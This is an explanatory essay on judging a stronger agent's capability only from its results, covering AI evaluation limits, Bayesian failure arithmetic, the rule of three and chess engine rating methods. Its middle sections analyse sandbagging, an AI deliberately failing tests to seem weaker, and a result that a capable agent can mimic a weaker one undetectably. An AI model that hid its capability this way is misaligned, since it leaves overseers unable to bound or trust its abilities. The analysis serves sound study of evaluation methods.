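# Inferring a stronger agent's capability only from its effects on the world

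## What results can reveal about an agent you cannot follow

Inferring capability from results means judging what an agent can do only from what it brings about. The agent may be a chess program, a fund manager, a team of wartime codebreakers or an AI model that writes software. Observers use this method when they cannot check the agent's reasoning, which is usually the case when the agent is stronger than they are. A club player going through a grandmaster's game will often miss why a move was good, but can still see who won, and a long enough run of results supports some conclusion about the grandmaster's strength. How firm that conclusion can be, and whether it sets a maximum as well as a minimum, depends a good deal on what the observer already knows about the agent's aims and effort.

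### Capability, performance and bounds

An agent's *capability* is the best it can do on a stated set of tasks, with stated resources, when it tries. Its *performance* is what it did when observed, which may fall short of its capability. *Evidence from results* consists only of outcomes (wins, scores, events) and leaves out the agent's reasons and internal workings. An observer would like to use this evidence to find a *lower bound*, a level of capability the agent at least reaches, and an *upper bound*, a level it does not exceed.

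The condition about trying comes from the philosophy of abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, applied it to AI, arguing that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no stand on whether a model is really an agent. To interpret a result on their account, the evaluator must first decide what counts as success. If Kevin says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries, but the examiner has only Yuan vases to show him, a good score supports his claim only to the extent that vases from the two dynasties are alike. The evaluator must also decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns a list of text fragments into a score for every possible next fragment.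 They count the prompt, the sampling procedure and any attached tools as background conditions.

Those background conditions can matter a lot. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (memory errors that attackers use to hijack programs) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put different supporting software around the same model, which exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The original 5% was a valid lower bound, but as an upper bound it was too low by a factor of twenty. Trying to bring out an agent's full capability in this way is called *elicitation*. Since evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything, Barnett and Thiergart conclude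 that AI evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper ones.

Even a lower bound on an agent's capability may not apply far beyond the test that produced it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but the problems in real networks don't come from the set. Failures are even harder to interpret. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that explores a 3D environment for a reward hidden from view. The agent may fail because it lacks memory or navigation skill, or because it doesn't understand that hidden things still exist, and the failure alone is consistent with any of these. The paper proposes varying the tasks and inferring several abilities at once from the pattern of successes and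 failures.

### Surer of the win, less sure of the moves

An observer who cannot follow a stronger agent's reasoning can still have expectations about its results. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who tried to write a story about amplified intelligence and was told by an editor that nobody could write it. As the observer's opinion of a player in a game rises, the observer becomes more confident that the player will win but less sure what the player will do next.

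A weaker player cannot predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could would be as good as Deep Blue, because they could play the same moves. Deep Blue's own programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built it, but they knew that it would steer toward winning positions.

Arbital adds a thought experiment. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks each move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that the program has found something good that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The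 observer's belief about who will win therefore rests on a separate conviction that Deep Blue aims to win and is good at it, rather than on beliefs about single moves.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's whole computation on paper and so predict every move. That seems right, and it means the unpredictability is relative to the time available. The unpredictability also disappears when the domain is small and closed enough. A careful child already knows the best play in noughts and crosses, so a superior intelligence cannot find a better one. Such a game has a low *ceiling*, the point at which a task can no longer separate a strong agent from a stronger one. Two players who never lose at noughts and crosses may differ greatly in skill at chess. The game does provide a true upper bound, since no player can do better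 than draw against a careful opponent.

### Optimization power

How much a result says about an agent depends partly on how easily the result could have come about by accident. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this thought into a number. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that is at least as good, by that ranking, as the outcome it achieved. The agent's *optimization power*, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

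optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If some outcomes are more likely than others without the agent's help, this share weights each outcome by its probability without that help.

The measure needs the agent's goal as an input, because the same result can score differently under different goals. Suppose a panel has ten switches, and so 1,024 possible settings, and an agent leaves every switch on. If it wanted as many switches on as possible, no other setting is as good, and the result is worth 10 bits. If it cared only about having the leftmost switch on, 512 settings are equally good, and the result is worth 1 bit. If it wanted as many switches off as possible, every setting is at least as good, and the result is worth 0 bits.

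Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and an imaginary mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. He answers that the observer must use some of the evidence to infer the mind's goal and some to infer its power. Together, the two inferences must then predict further outcomes well enough to justify the extra assumption of a mind.

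Commenters on the essay also pointed out that the measure ignores how many tries the agent had. A blind search that can recognise its target has about a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-1,024 target within 1,024 tries. Another commenter asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which also gets people unlikely things. A third pointed out that an observer needs to know what a capable agent would have done, as well as how improbable the outcome was under chance. If every optimizer of some kind achieves at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against such an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

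### Separating goals from competence

Without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out an agent's goal from its behaviour and then use that goal to judge its competence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by describing an agent with a reward function, which scores how much the agent wants things, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, blunders and biases. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that is a fixed routine, which produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

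Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations of an agent's behaviour does not help identify its goals. They measure the length of an explanation by the shortest program that states it, in some reasonable programming language. Every explanation has to encode the behaviour somehow, so one that describes a fixed routine with no goal is about as short as an explanation can get. So is one in which the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has a rival of nearly equal length, in which the agent has the opposite goal and is systematically wrong in pursuing it. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail.

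Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is improbable, but Bob has been betting like a man who holds them. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and went by the odds. Perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and went by his manner. The goals are exact opposites and the call is the same. The verdict on her competence changes with the goal, though: as a bid for money the call was sound, and as an attempt to lose it was probably a mistake, since Bob's hand is probably the worse one. A look at how Alice reasoned could settle it, and an observer confined to results does not get one. (In life one would watch her on other evenings, say when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who judge each other this way are already making large assumptions about what people want.)

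This also limits Yudkowsky's requirement that a supposed goal be useful for making predictions. Explanations that imply the same behaviour everywhere make the same predictions, so we cannot use predictive success to choose between them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about AI safety tests. If two hypotheses about a model's aims imply the same behaviour under evaluation, no finite behavioural test can separate them, even if they imply different behaviour elsewhere.

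Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward on some of the tasks. With these assumptions, a neural network could learn the planners of simulated agents that moved around small grids and had built-in faults, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong fault, but this gain was far smaller than the loss from the network's own inaccuracy.

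Competitive games provide much of the missing information about an agent's goals. The rules define a win, and players usually have reasons to want one, so people can fit Elo ratings to chess results without first asking what the players want.

### What a failure is worth

Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to an agent having some capability. If a capable agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts and an incapable one never succeeds, then a single success proves that the agent has the capability.

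Failures need some arithmetic. A capable agent that tries will fail three times running with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and an incapable one with probability 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(capable | three failures) = (0.5 × 0.008) ÷ (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.008.

That would do as an upper bound for most purposes. But if a capable agent has a 0.3 probability of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming to seem weaker) throughout the test, its chance of failing three times rises from 0.008 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.3056. After three failures, the probability that the agent is capable is then 0.3056 ÷ 1.3056, or about 0.234, and further failures barely lower it.

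| Failures in a row | P(capable), if the agent always tries | P(capable), if a capable agent may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.231 |

The right-hand column never goes below 0.3 ÷ 1.3, about 0.231. By the third failure, nearly all the remaining probability of capability comes from agents that are holding back, which were certain to fail anyway. This limit assumes that those agents hold back throughout. If a capable agent decided afresh before each trial whether to hold back, three failures would leave a probability of about 0.08, and enough failures would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

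If an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that an agent can pass a test, and a capable agent would hold back throughout with probability *h*, then repeated failures can never lower the observer's probability that the agent is capable below *h* ÷ (1 + *h*). When *h* is 0.01, this floor is just under 0.01. An upper bound on capability inferred from failures is therefore about as good as the observer's grounds for thinking that the agent tried, and more failures on the same test cannot supply those grounds.

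Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved a general version of this for *black-box tests*, which use only an agent's inputs and outputs. In his model, each agent sorts inputs into classes, cannot distinguish inputs within a class, and bases its reply only on the class. An agent that cannot distinguish two questions with different right answers must give both the same reply, so it gets at least one wrong whatever it intends. An agent that draws finer distinctions can ignore them and answer exactly as the weaker agent would, in which case no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell the two agents apart.

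The theorem proves that such a copy exists but doesn't show that the agent can find it. The imitator has to know how the weaker agent behaves, and it may get this wrong. Mahran notes, though, that a failed imitation doesn't by itself expose the agent, because some possible honest agent would behave the same way. To identify concealment, the evaluator needs a prior idea of how honest weak agents fail. His results cover agents that carry no memory from one question to the next. Strictly, they concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but not sufficient. Within those limits, his results are consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's view of upper bounds, and he identifies the agent's cooperation as what would restore such a bound.

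### The rule of three

If an agent fails all of a long run of *n* independent trials, the *rule of three* puts its success rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true success rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

The rule is familiar in medicine, where the event counted as a "success" is usually a harm to the patient. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule puts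 the risk below 3/167, or 1.8%. The old contrast agent's known risk was 0.15%, so these results don't rule out a risk nearly twelve times as high for the new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI models. For example, if a model fails a problem in all 128 attempts, its success rate on that problem is below about 3/128, or 2.3%.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, that the success rate is the same in each, and that somebody would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. This question seems even more useful when the agent is stronger than its judge, because the judge may not recognise a correct answer. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the agent were given new supporting software, as GPT-4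 Turbo was in Project Naptime, the count of trials would have to restart from zero.

Most importantly, the rule bounds only the agent's performance on the test. If an agent deliberately fails every trial, its success rate is zero, and after 128 failures the rule correctly puts that rate below 2.3%. In the worked example, the probability that the agent has the capability would still be 0.231.

The rule also leaves out what the observer knew beforehand, which Winkler and colleagues show matters more than usual when there are no successes on record. For the contrast agent, they start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, the 95% limit is then 0.11% instead of the rule's 1.8%. The priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance also disagree, and after ten clean trials they can put the limit anywhere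 from nearly zero to 24%.

The assumption that an incapable agent never succeeds often rests only on a long run in which none did. A medical case shows how much that assumption matters. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, Casey certainly had it. If the false-positive rate is 3/13,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, the probability that she had it is only about 2%. Smith and co-authors estimate the rate at 1/14,000, which makes the probability about 5%. Similarly, a first success by an agent that nobody expected to succeed can be weak evidence of capability, if the capability is rare enough and luck or a leaked answer could have produced the success.

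## Chess engines rated by their match results

Chess programs, or engines, long ago became too strong for people to judge by their moves. Developers instead rank them by their results, using exact methods that include error margins and rules for when to stop counting results. In 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, the people at the board still tried to judge the machine by its moves.

### Deep Blue's moves in 1997

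Kasparov won the first of the six games. Near the end, Deep Blue was about to play the move that would have delayed defeat the longest, but at the last second it switched to one so bad that its team resigned. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, says in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that a bug had made the program play at random. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

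In the second game, Kasparov left two pawns for Deep Blue's queen to take. Engines of the time usually took material when they could, and taking the pawns would have freed Kasparov's pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved its bishop to a square where it restricted those pieces. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM of secretly using a grandmaster. Silver (2015) reported in *Deep Blue's cheating move* that three leading engines of the time all chose the same pawn exchange. They also rated the queen move as acceptable, provided the bishop move came next.

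Deep Blue later put its king on the wrong square, which gave Kasparov a way to force a draw, but he resigned without finding it. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had assumed such a machine would never allow a draw. Campbell suspects that the random move in the first game had already led Kasparov to overrate the program. Kasparov, through Greengard, calls this ridiculous, and Campbell admits he doesn't know.

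Kasparov, one of the best judges of chess moves in history, mistook a strong machine move for a human one and a mistake for sound play. Arbital's rule of thumb that a surprising move from a strong player is probably good may well hold on average, but it is a poor guide to any single move. Deep Blue chose one of its moves in the first game at random. When Kasparov later went through the games with modern engines, he found that Deep Blue had not played as well as everyone had believed. He told O'Neill (2017), in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*, that he himself had played "embarrassingly below my level".

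Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match. We can read that result without interpreting any moves, but six games are a very small sample. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, recalled that he had thought a drawn match was the most likely outcome and still expected one before the last game.

### From scores to ratings

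An Elo rating is a number fitted to match results so that the gap between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a technical paper from the international chess federation FIDE, gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player's expected score is 0.64 with a 100-point lead, 0.76 with a 200-point lead, and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. The scale's starting point is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Arpad Elo, who devised the system,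 originally wanted 1500 to be the median rating among players keen enough to join the US Chess Federation.

To rate a pool of engines, a program looks for the set of ratings that best predicts all their results. In the simplest version, it raises every engine that has scored more than its rating predicts, lowers every engine that has scored less, and repeats this until each predicted total matches the actual one. This allows two engines to be compared even if they have never played each other. If A scores 0.64 against B, and B scores 0.64 against C, the ratings put A 200 points above C and predict that A would score 0.76 against C. If A and C then play and the score is different, the program has to choose ratings that don't fit every result exactly, because one number per engine cannot represent an engine that does unusually well against one particular rival.

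The rating also needs an error margin. Suppose a new engine plays 1,000 games against an old one, winning 25%, drawing 60% and losing 15%.

- Its score is 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the formula run backwards gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 35 points.
- The variance of a single result is 0.25 × 1² + 0.60 × 0.5² − 0.55² = 0.0975, so the standard deviation is about 0.312.
- The standard error of the average over 1,000 games is 0.312 ÷ √1,000, or 0.0099, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.019.
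- Near a score of 0.55, each hundredth of a point is worth about 7 rating points, so the margin on the gap is about 14.

The new engine is therefore probably between 21 and 49 points stronger. The match results give an upper bound on the gap as well as a lower one, which results often cannot do. An engine plays as well as its code and computer allow (unless somebody has switched on a weaker setting), so its losses are as informative as its wins. The upper bound applies only under the conditions of the match, such as the time per move.

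The same arithmetic applied to Deep Blue's two wins, three draws and one loss against Kasparov gives it a lead of 58 points, with a range from about 140 points below him to about 310 above. The approximation is crude for six games, but a better method would still give a wide range.

### The price of a small gain

Most engine development now consists of very small improvements. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, gets stronger through a long series of changes, and a good change typically adds 0.5 to 2 rating points. To detect a gain that small, a test needs high *statistical power*, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists.

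Take a true gain of 2 points, with 60% of games drawn. A 2-point gap raises the expected score by only 0.0029, while the standard deviation of a single game is about 0.316. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a useless change and a 5% chance of rejecting a change that really adds 2 points. The pass mark must then lie 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the true gain must lie another 1.645 standard errors above the pass mark. The number of games needed is

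n = (3.29 × 0.316 ÷ 0.0029)² ≈ 130,000.

Detecting a 10-point rating gain would take about 5,000 games, and detecting a 1-point gain would take over half a million, because the number of games required is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

Hobbyists often play far fewer games than this. Uski, in *Stockfish 17*, played 400 games between Stockfish 17 and its predecessor, Stockfish 16.1, got 96 wins, 95 losses and 209 draws, and concluded that six months had brought minimal progress. Another forum member replied with 200 games under different conditions, in which the new version came out 30 rating points ahead. The margins of error are about 24 points for the first result and 29 for the second, so a gap of 16 points would fit both. Later tests found that gap when Pohl (2026), who has run engine rating lists for years, played each version 3,000 times against a newer Stockfish.

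### How Fishtest decides when to stop

Fishtest, Stockfish's public testing system, uses volunteers' computers to play each proposed version against the current one. It runs a *sequential probability ratio test*, which checks the results repeatedly and stops once the evidence is strong enough, instead of after a fixed number of games. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level until it came out favourably would let through far more than 5% of useless changes, because each repeat adds another chance of a lucky result. The sequential test's stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

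The tester first states two hypotheses about the difference in strength between the versions. For a change that should add strength, the null hypothesis H0 might be a gain of 0 and the alternative H1 a gain of 2 points. The system then keeps a running total, the log-likelihood ratio. For every result, it divides the probability of that result under H1 by its probability under H0 and adds the natural logarithm of the quotient to the total.

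Suppose again that 60% of games end in draws. Under H0, the new version wins 20% of games and loses 20%. Under H1, it wins 20.29% and loses 19.71%. Each win adds 0.0143 to the total, and each loss subtracts 0.0145. A draw adds nothing because it is equally probable under both hypotheses.

The test stops when the total reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), which is 2.94, or falls to −2.94. The change passes at the upper bound, where the results are 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and fails at the lower bound.

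This saves many games. In the example, the average test takes about 64,000 games if either hypothesis is exactly true, and about 105,000 if the true gain is 1 point, halfway between them. Both are below the 130,000 of the fixed-length test, although an unlucky test can run longer. In *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 − elo0) difference*, Michel, a contributor to the computer-chess forum TalkChess, showed that the expected length still grows with the inverse square of the distance between the two hypotheses, so halving the distance quadruples the expected number of games, as it does in a fixed-length test.

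Fishtest plays games in pairs, with both games starting from the same opening and the engines swapping colours. A version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair, and the test counts these five outcomes instead of individual wins, draws and losses. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel reports that the correlation between the two games is "real and quite strong". An opening that favours White tends to give each engine one win, and a test that ignored this would treat the opening's effect as noise in the engines.

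A test from late 2024 shows how much this matters. A developer had replaced two tuning numbers in Stockfish with their average, and Fishtest had to check that the simpler program was no weaker. The log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241208-1852* (2024) gives 122,336 games, with 31,499 wins, 31,372 losses and 59,465 draws. As 61,168 pairs, they came out like this:

| Points for the new version | Number of pairs |
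|---|---|
| 0 | 336 |
| ½ | 14,535 |
| 1 | 31,301 |
| 1½ | 14,658 |
| 2 | 338 |

The variance of these pair scores is 0.130. If the games had been independent, the same wins, draws and losses would have given 0.257. Scoring by pairs therefore roughly halved the variance and the number of games needed.

The hypotheses in this test were a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25 on a scale called *normalized Elo*. An ordinary Elo gap depends only on the score. Normalized Elo divides the advantage in score by the standard deviation of a result and multiplies by a constant of about 347, so it measures how easy a difference is to detect against the noise. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that this scale is useful because the expected length of a test then depends only on the chosen bounds, whatever the draw rate or the set of openings.

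A reader can check the verdict by hand. The new version's lead of 127 wins is worth 0.706 normalized points. For hypotheses this close together, the log-likelihood ratio is very nearly

games × (H1 − H0) × (result − midpoint of H0 and H1) ÷ 347.4²

which comes to 122,336 × 2 × (0.706 + 0.75) ÷ 120,700, or 2.95. The log records 2.95, just over the bound. (Fishtest itself uses a *generalized* version of the test. The two hypotheses fix only the size of the gain and leave open how common each of the five outcomes is, so the system fills in the frequencies that best match the data.)

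In ordinary Elo, the new version leads by about 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so it may still be slightly weaker than the old one. The test was designed only to choose between two hypotheses, and the tutorial *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* warns that a pass does not give the exact size of the gain. A test also tends to pass when chance has favored the new version, so a naive estimate taken at that moment is usually too high. Fishtest uses a separate formula to estimate the gain from a finished test.

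This change also passed a test with more thinking time, over another 101,400 games. If a change's true effect exactly matches H0 in both tests, and the results are independent, it has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. This gives some protection against accepting useless changes in a project that tests so many ideas, most of which presumably do nothing.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Draws became a serious problem for engine testers as engines improved, because they shrink the gap between two engines' scores. They also make the scores steadier, which partly helps. If the engine in the 1,000-game example had scored its 0.55 without any draws, the margin of error would have been 22 points instead of 14. The table shows how the advantage of an engine that wins 52% of decisive games changes as draws become more common, with the same 5% error rates and a fixed number of games.

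| Draw rate | Rating gap | Games needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 6,800 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 17,000 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 68,000 |
| 98.7% | 0.2 | 520,000 |

In every row, the test needs about 6,800 decisive games, and the remaining games are draws. The last row comes from a model fitted to Stockfish's games, given in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). In that model, 98.7% of games that reach a position the engine considers exactly level, with about three quarters of the material still on the board, end in draws. Correspondence games, in which players may consult engines for days over a move, now mostly end in draws too. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive game in the world championship that began in 2022.

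In August 2021 Fishtest moved to openings that give White a clear advantage. Pohl took the openings from human games and announced the switch in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021). He expected the draw rate to fall from around 90% to around 50%. The openings lie near the border between a win and a draw, where White wins about half the time. If both engines win as White, or both draw as Black, the pair of games ends level. If one engine wins as White and draws as Black, it wins the pair by 1½ to ½. In the 2024 test, which compared two versions of almost identical strength, 49% of pairs had a winner. If games were independent, fewer than one pair in five would have a winner at a 90% draw rate, and about one in forty at 98.7%.

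The developers adopted the openings as a trial, planning to repeat the comparison after some months and go back if the old, balanced set gave a significantly better result in normalized Elo. In Matovic's *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (2024), a forum discussion, Pohl cites three Fishtest runs of 60,000 games each that compared his set with two balanced ones, and says his "blew the balanced openings out of the water". Pohl is not a neutral judge of his own openings, but the Stockfish project ran the tests and kept the unbalanced approach. Another contributor to *ELO rating* adds that in June 2023 Stockfish stopped using balanced openings in its regression tests, which measure progress between releases, because decisive games had become too rare to be worth the computing time.

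Testers have complaints about unbalanced openings. The proposal to switch to them included the caveat that they would favour changes that help in sharp positions. A Stockfish maintainer later reported a case in which the same change produced quite different gains with balanced and unbalanced openings, though he thought the overall experience was good. In *The trouble with UHO*, Kappe asked whether results from unbalanced openings predict results from balanced ones. It seemed intuitively right to him, but he knew of no experiment that tested it. For the strongest engines, such an experiment would take a lot of computing, for the same reason that testers gave up balanced openings.

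Some of the openings are also too lopsided to be useful. PavelChess, in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, used 500 openings from a later set to play Stockfish against a copy of itself that could search only half as many positions. In about a quarter of them, even the version with the full search lost as Black. A change worth a point or two can't save such a game, so the pair of games will almost certainly end in a tie. The maintainers replied that they were tracking the problem and saw no urgent need for a new set.

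Another objection is that the measured gap between two engines depends on the openings as well as on the engines' strength. In Matovic's discussion, Dann Corbit imagines a ten-game match that the stronger engine would win with four wins and six draws. If two of the openings were already won for the weaker engine, the result might become five wins, three draws and two losses. The stronger engine's lead would fall from 147 rating points to 108, although neither engine had changed. Corbit doubts that this affects the order of the top engines, which seems right.

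### What the rating lists agree on

Several groups of enthusiasts publish engine ratings, and an engine's rating varies widely from list to list. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, has the same code on every list.

| List | Conditions | Date | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer Random | Shuffled starting positions, fast games | September 2026 | 4093 ± 9 |
| Pohl | Unbalanced openings, 30 minutes per engine | November 2026 | 3875 ± 8 |
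| CCRL, Chess324 | A different set of shuffled positions | September 2026 | 3829 ± 5 |
| CEGT | 10 minutes per engine | February 2026 | 3612 ± 11 |

The CCRL figures come from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and the CEGT figure from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*. The highest rating is 481 points above the lowest, although each margin is at most 11. The margins apply to differences between ratings within a list, and each list has its own opponents, conditions and zero point. Pohl, for example, sets Stockfish 19, the release of September 2026, at 3905 and calculates the other ratings from there.

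Ratings near the top of a list are close, and the order isn't always settled. An engine called Reckless is 8 points above Stockfish 18 on CCRL's Fischer Random list and 7 points below it on the Chess324 list, and both differences are small enough that chance could produce them. On Pohl's list, each Stockfish release ranks above the one before, back to Stockfish 16, and the newest is 30 points above Stockfish 18. The Stockfish project reports the gain as "up to 44 points", with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. Pohl's games are long and Fishtest's are mostly short, so a difference between the two figures isn't surprising.

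Lists that avoid strongly unbalanced openings have had more trouble ranking the top engines. Barua (September 2024) noticed in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* that CCRL's slower list put a Stockfish version from February 2024 below one from June 2023, and the newest version lower still. He concluded that the site was becoming unreliable. A likelier explanation is that the top engines had reached the test's ceiling, with almost all their games against each other ending in draws and small accidents deciding the order.

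Draw rates depend on the engines as well as the openings. CCRL (2026) counted 45.9% draws in almost two million blitz games, but they involved 2,782 programs, many much weaker than Stockfish. On Pohl's list, which has only ten entries, all Stockfish or close to it in strength, 63.4% of games are drawn even from unbalanced openings. White wins 36.4%, and Black wins 40 of the 27,000 games. In Schröder (2026), *Diary STC rating list*, a development version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other strong engines, drew 62% and lost 5%.

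Some testers would rather change the opponents than the openings. One contributor to Matovic's discussion suggests having the top engines play much weaker programs from balanced openings and ranking them by how often they win. Two engines that always draw with each other might still win at different rates against weaker programs, and the ranking would be more useful to human players, who start from level positions. However, it would measure how well an engine beats weaker opponents, which is a somewhat different ability from playing well against an equal.

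Even a perfect ranking would only compare engines with others in the same pool. A visitor to the Lichess thread noted that Stockfish had a rating of 3700 and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura one of 3500 on the site Chess.com, and concluded that Nakamura was almost as good. The ratings come from separate pools, so the difference between them can't be used to predict how the two would score against each other. Pohl labels his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no human or "realistic" Elo numbers have existed for engines since they became superhuman. Connecting the two scales would require enough games between people and engines for the people to score some points, and people score almost none against engines at full strength. A list also can't show how far its leader is from perfect play, because the pool contains no perfect player, or whether some weak opponent outside the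 pool could beat it.

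## How far the best chess engines are from perfect play

No perfect chess player appears on the rating lists, so any upper bound on chess strength has to rest on argument. A perfect player is usually defined as one that never turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Most people who follow engines think that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If so, ratings must have a ceiling, because even a perfect player could not force a win against another. Estimates of that ceiling range from below 3,200, which engines have already passed, to about 10,000.

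### Regan's 25 percent

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who also tests chess players for cheating, approaches the ceiling from the engine's side. In the University at Buffalo notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he defines a strategy as *top-class* if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opposing strategy. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, then no player of any kind can average more than 75% against it, and by the Elo formula no player can be more than

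400 × log₁₀(0.75 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 191 points

above it. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that nobody can have a rating higher than the 3800s. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class, provided they get a couple of hours per game and randomise their moves a little. Without the randomness, an opponent who knew the engine's replies in advance could steer toward positions where it goes wrong.

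The argument depends on its premise about "every possible opposing strategy". Matches can't establish that premise because they only test an engine against opponents that somebody has built, though a single program that reliably scored above 75% would refute it. In an earlier version of the argument, *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan postulated that a slightly randomised Stockfish 8 would score 10–15% against any opponent, which put perfect play 300 to 380 points higher, at 3500–3600. He told a commenter that a program scoring over 90% would prove him wrong. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had just learned chess by playing against itself, had scored 64% against Stockfish 8, with 28 wins and 72 draws.

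If chess is a draw, a perfect opponent never loses, so Stockfish would have to draw half its games to score 25%. That allows it about a 1.1% chance per move of making a losing mistake in a 60-move game, and less than 0.6% in a 120-move game, against an opponent free to choose the most awkward positions available. Peter Gerdes, commenting on the 2017 essay, thought such accuracy highly unlikely if perfect play leaves only one good move at each turn, because engines still disagree about the best move. But engines that disagree also draw with each other most of the time, which suggests that many positions have several adequate moves.

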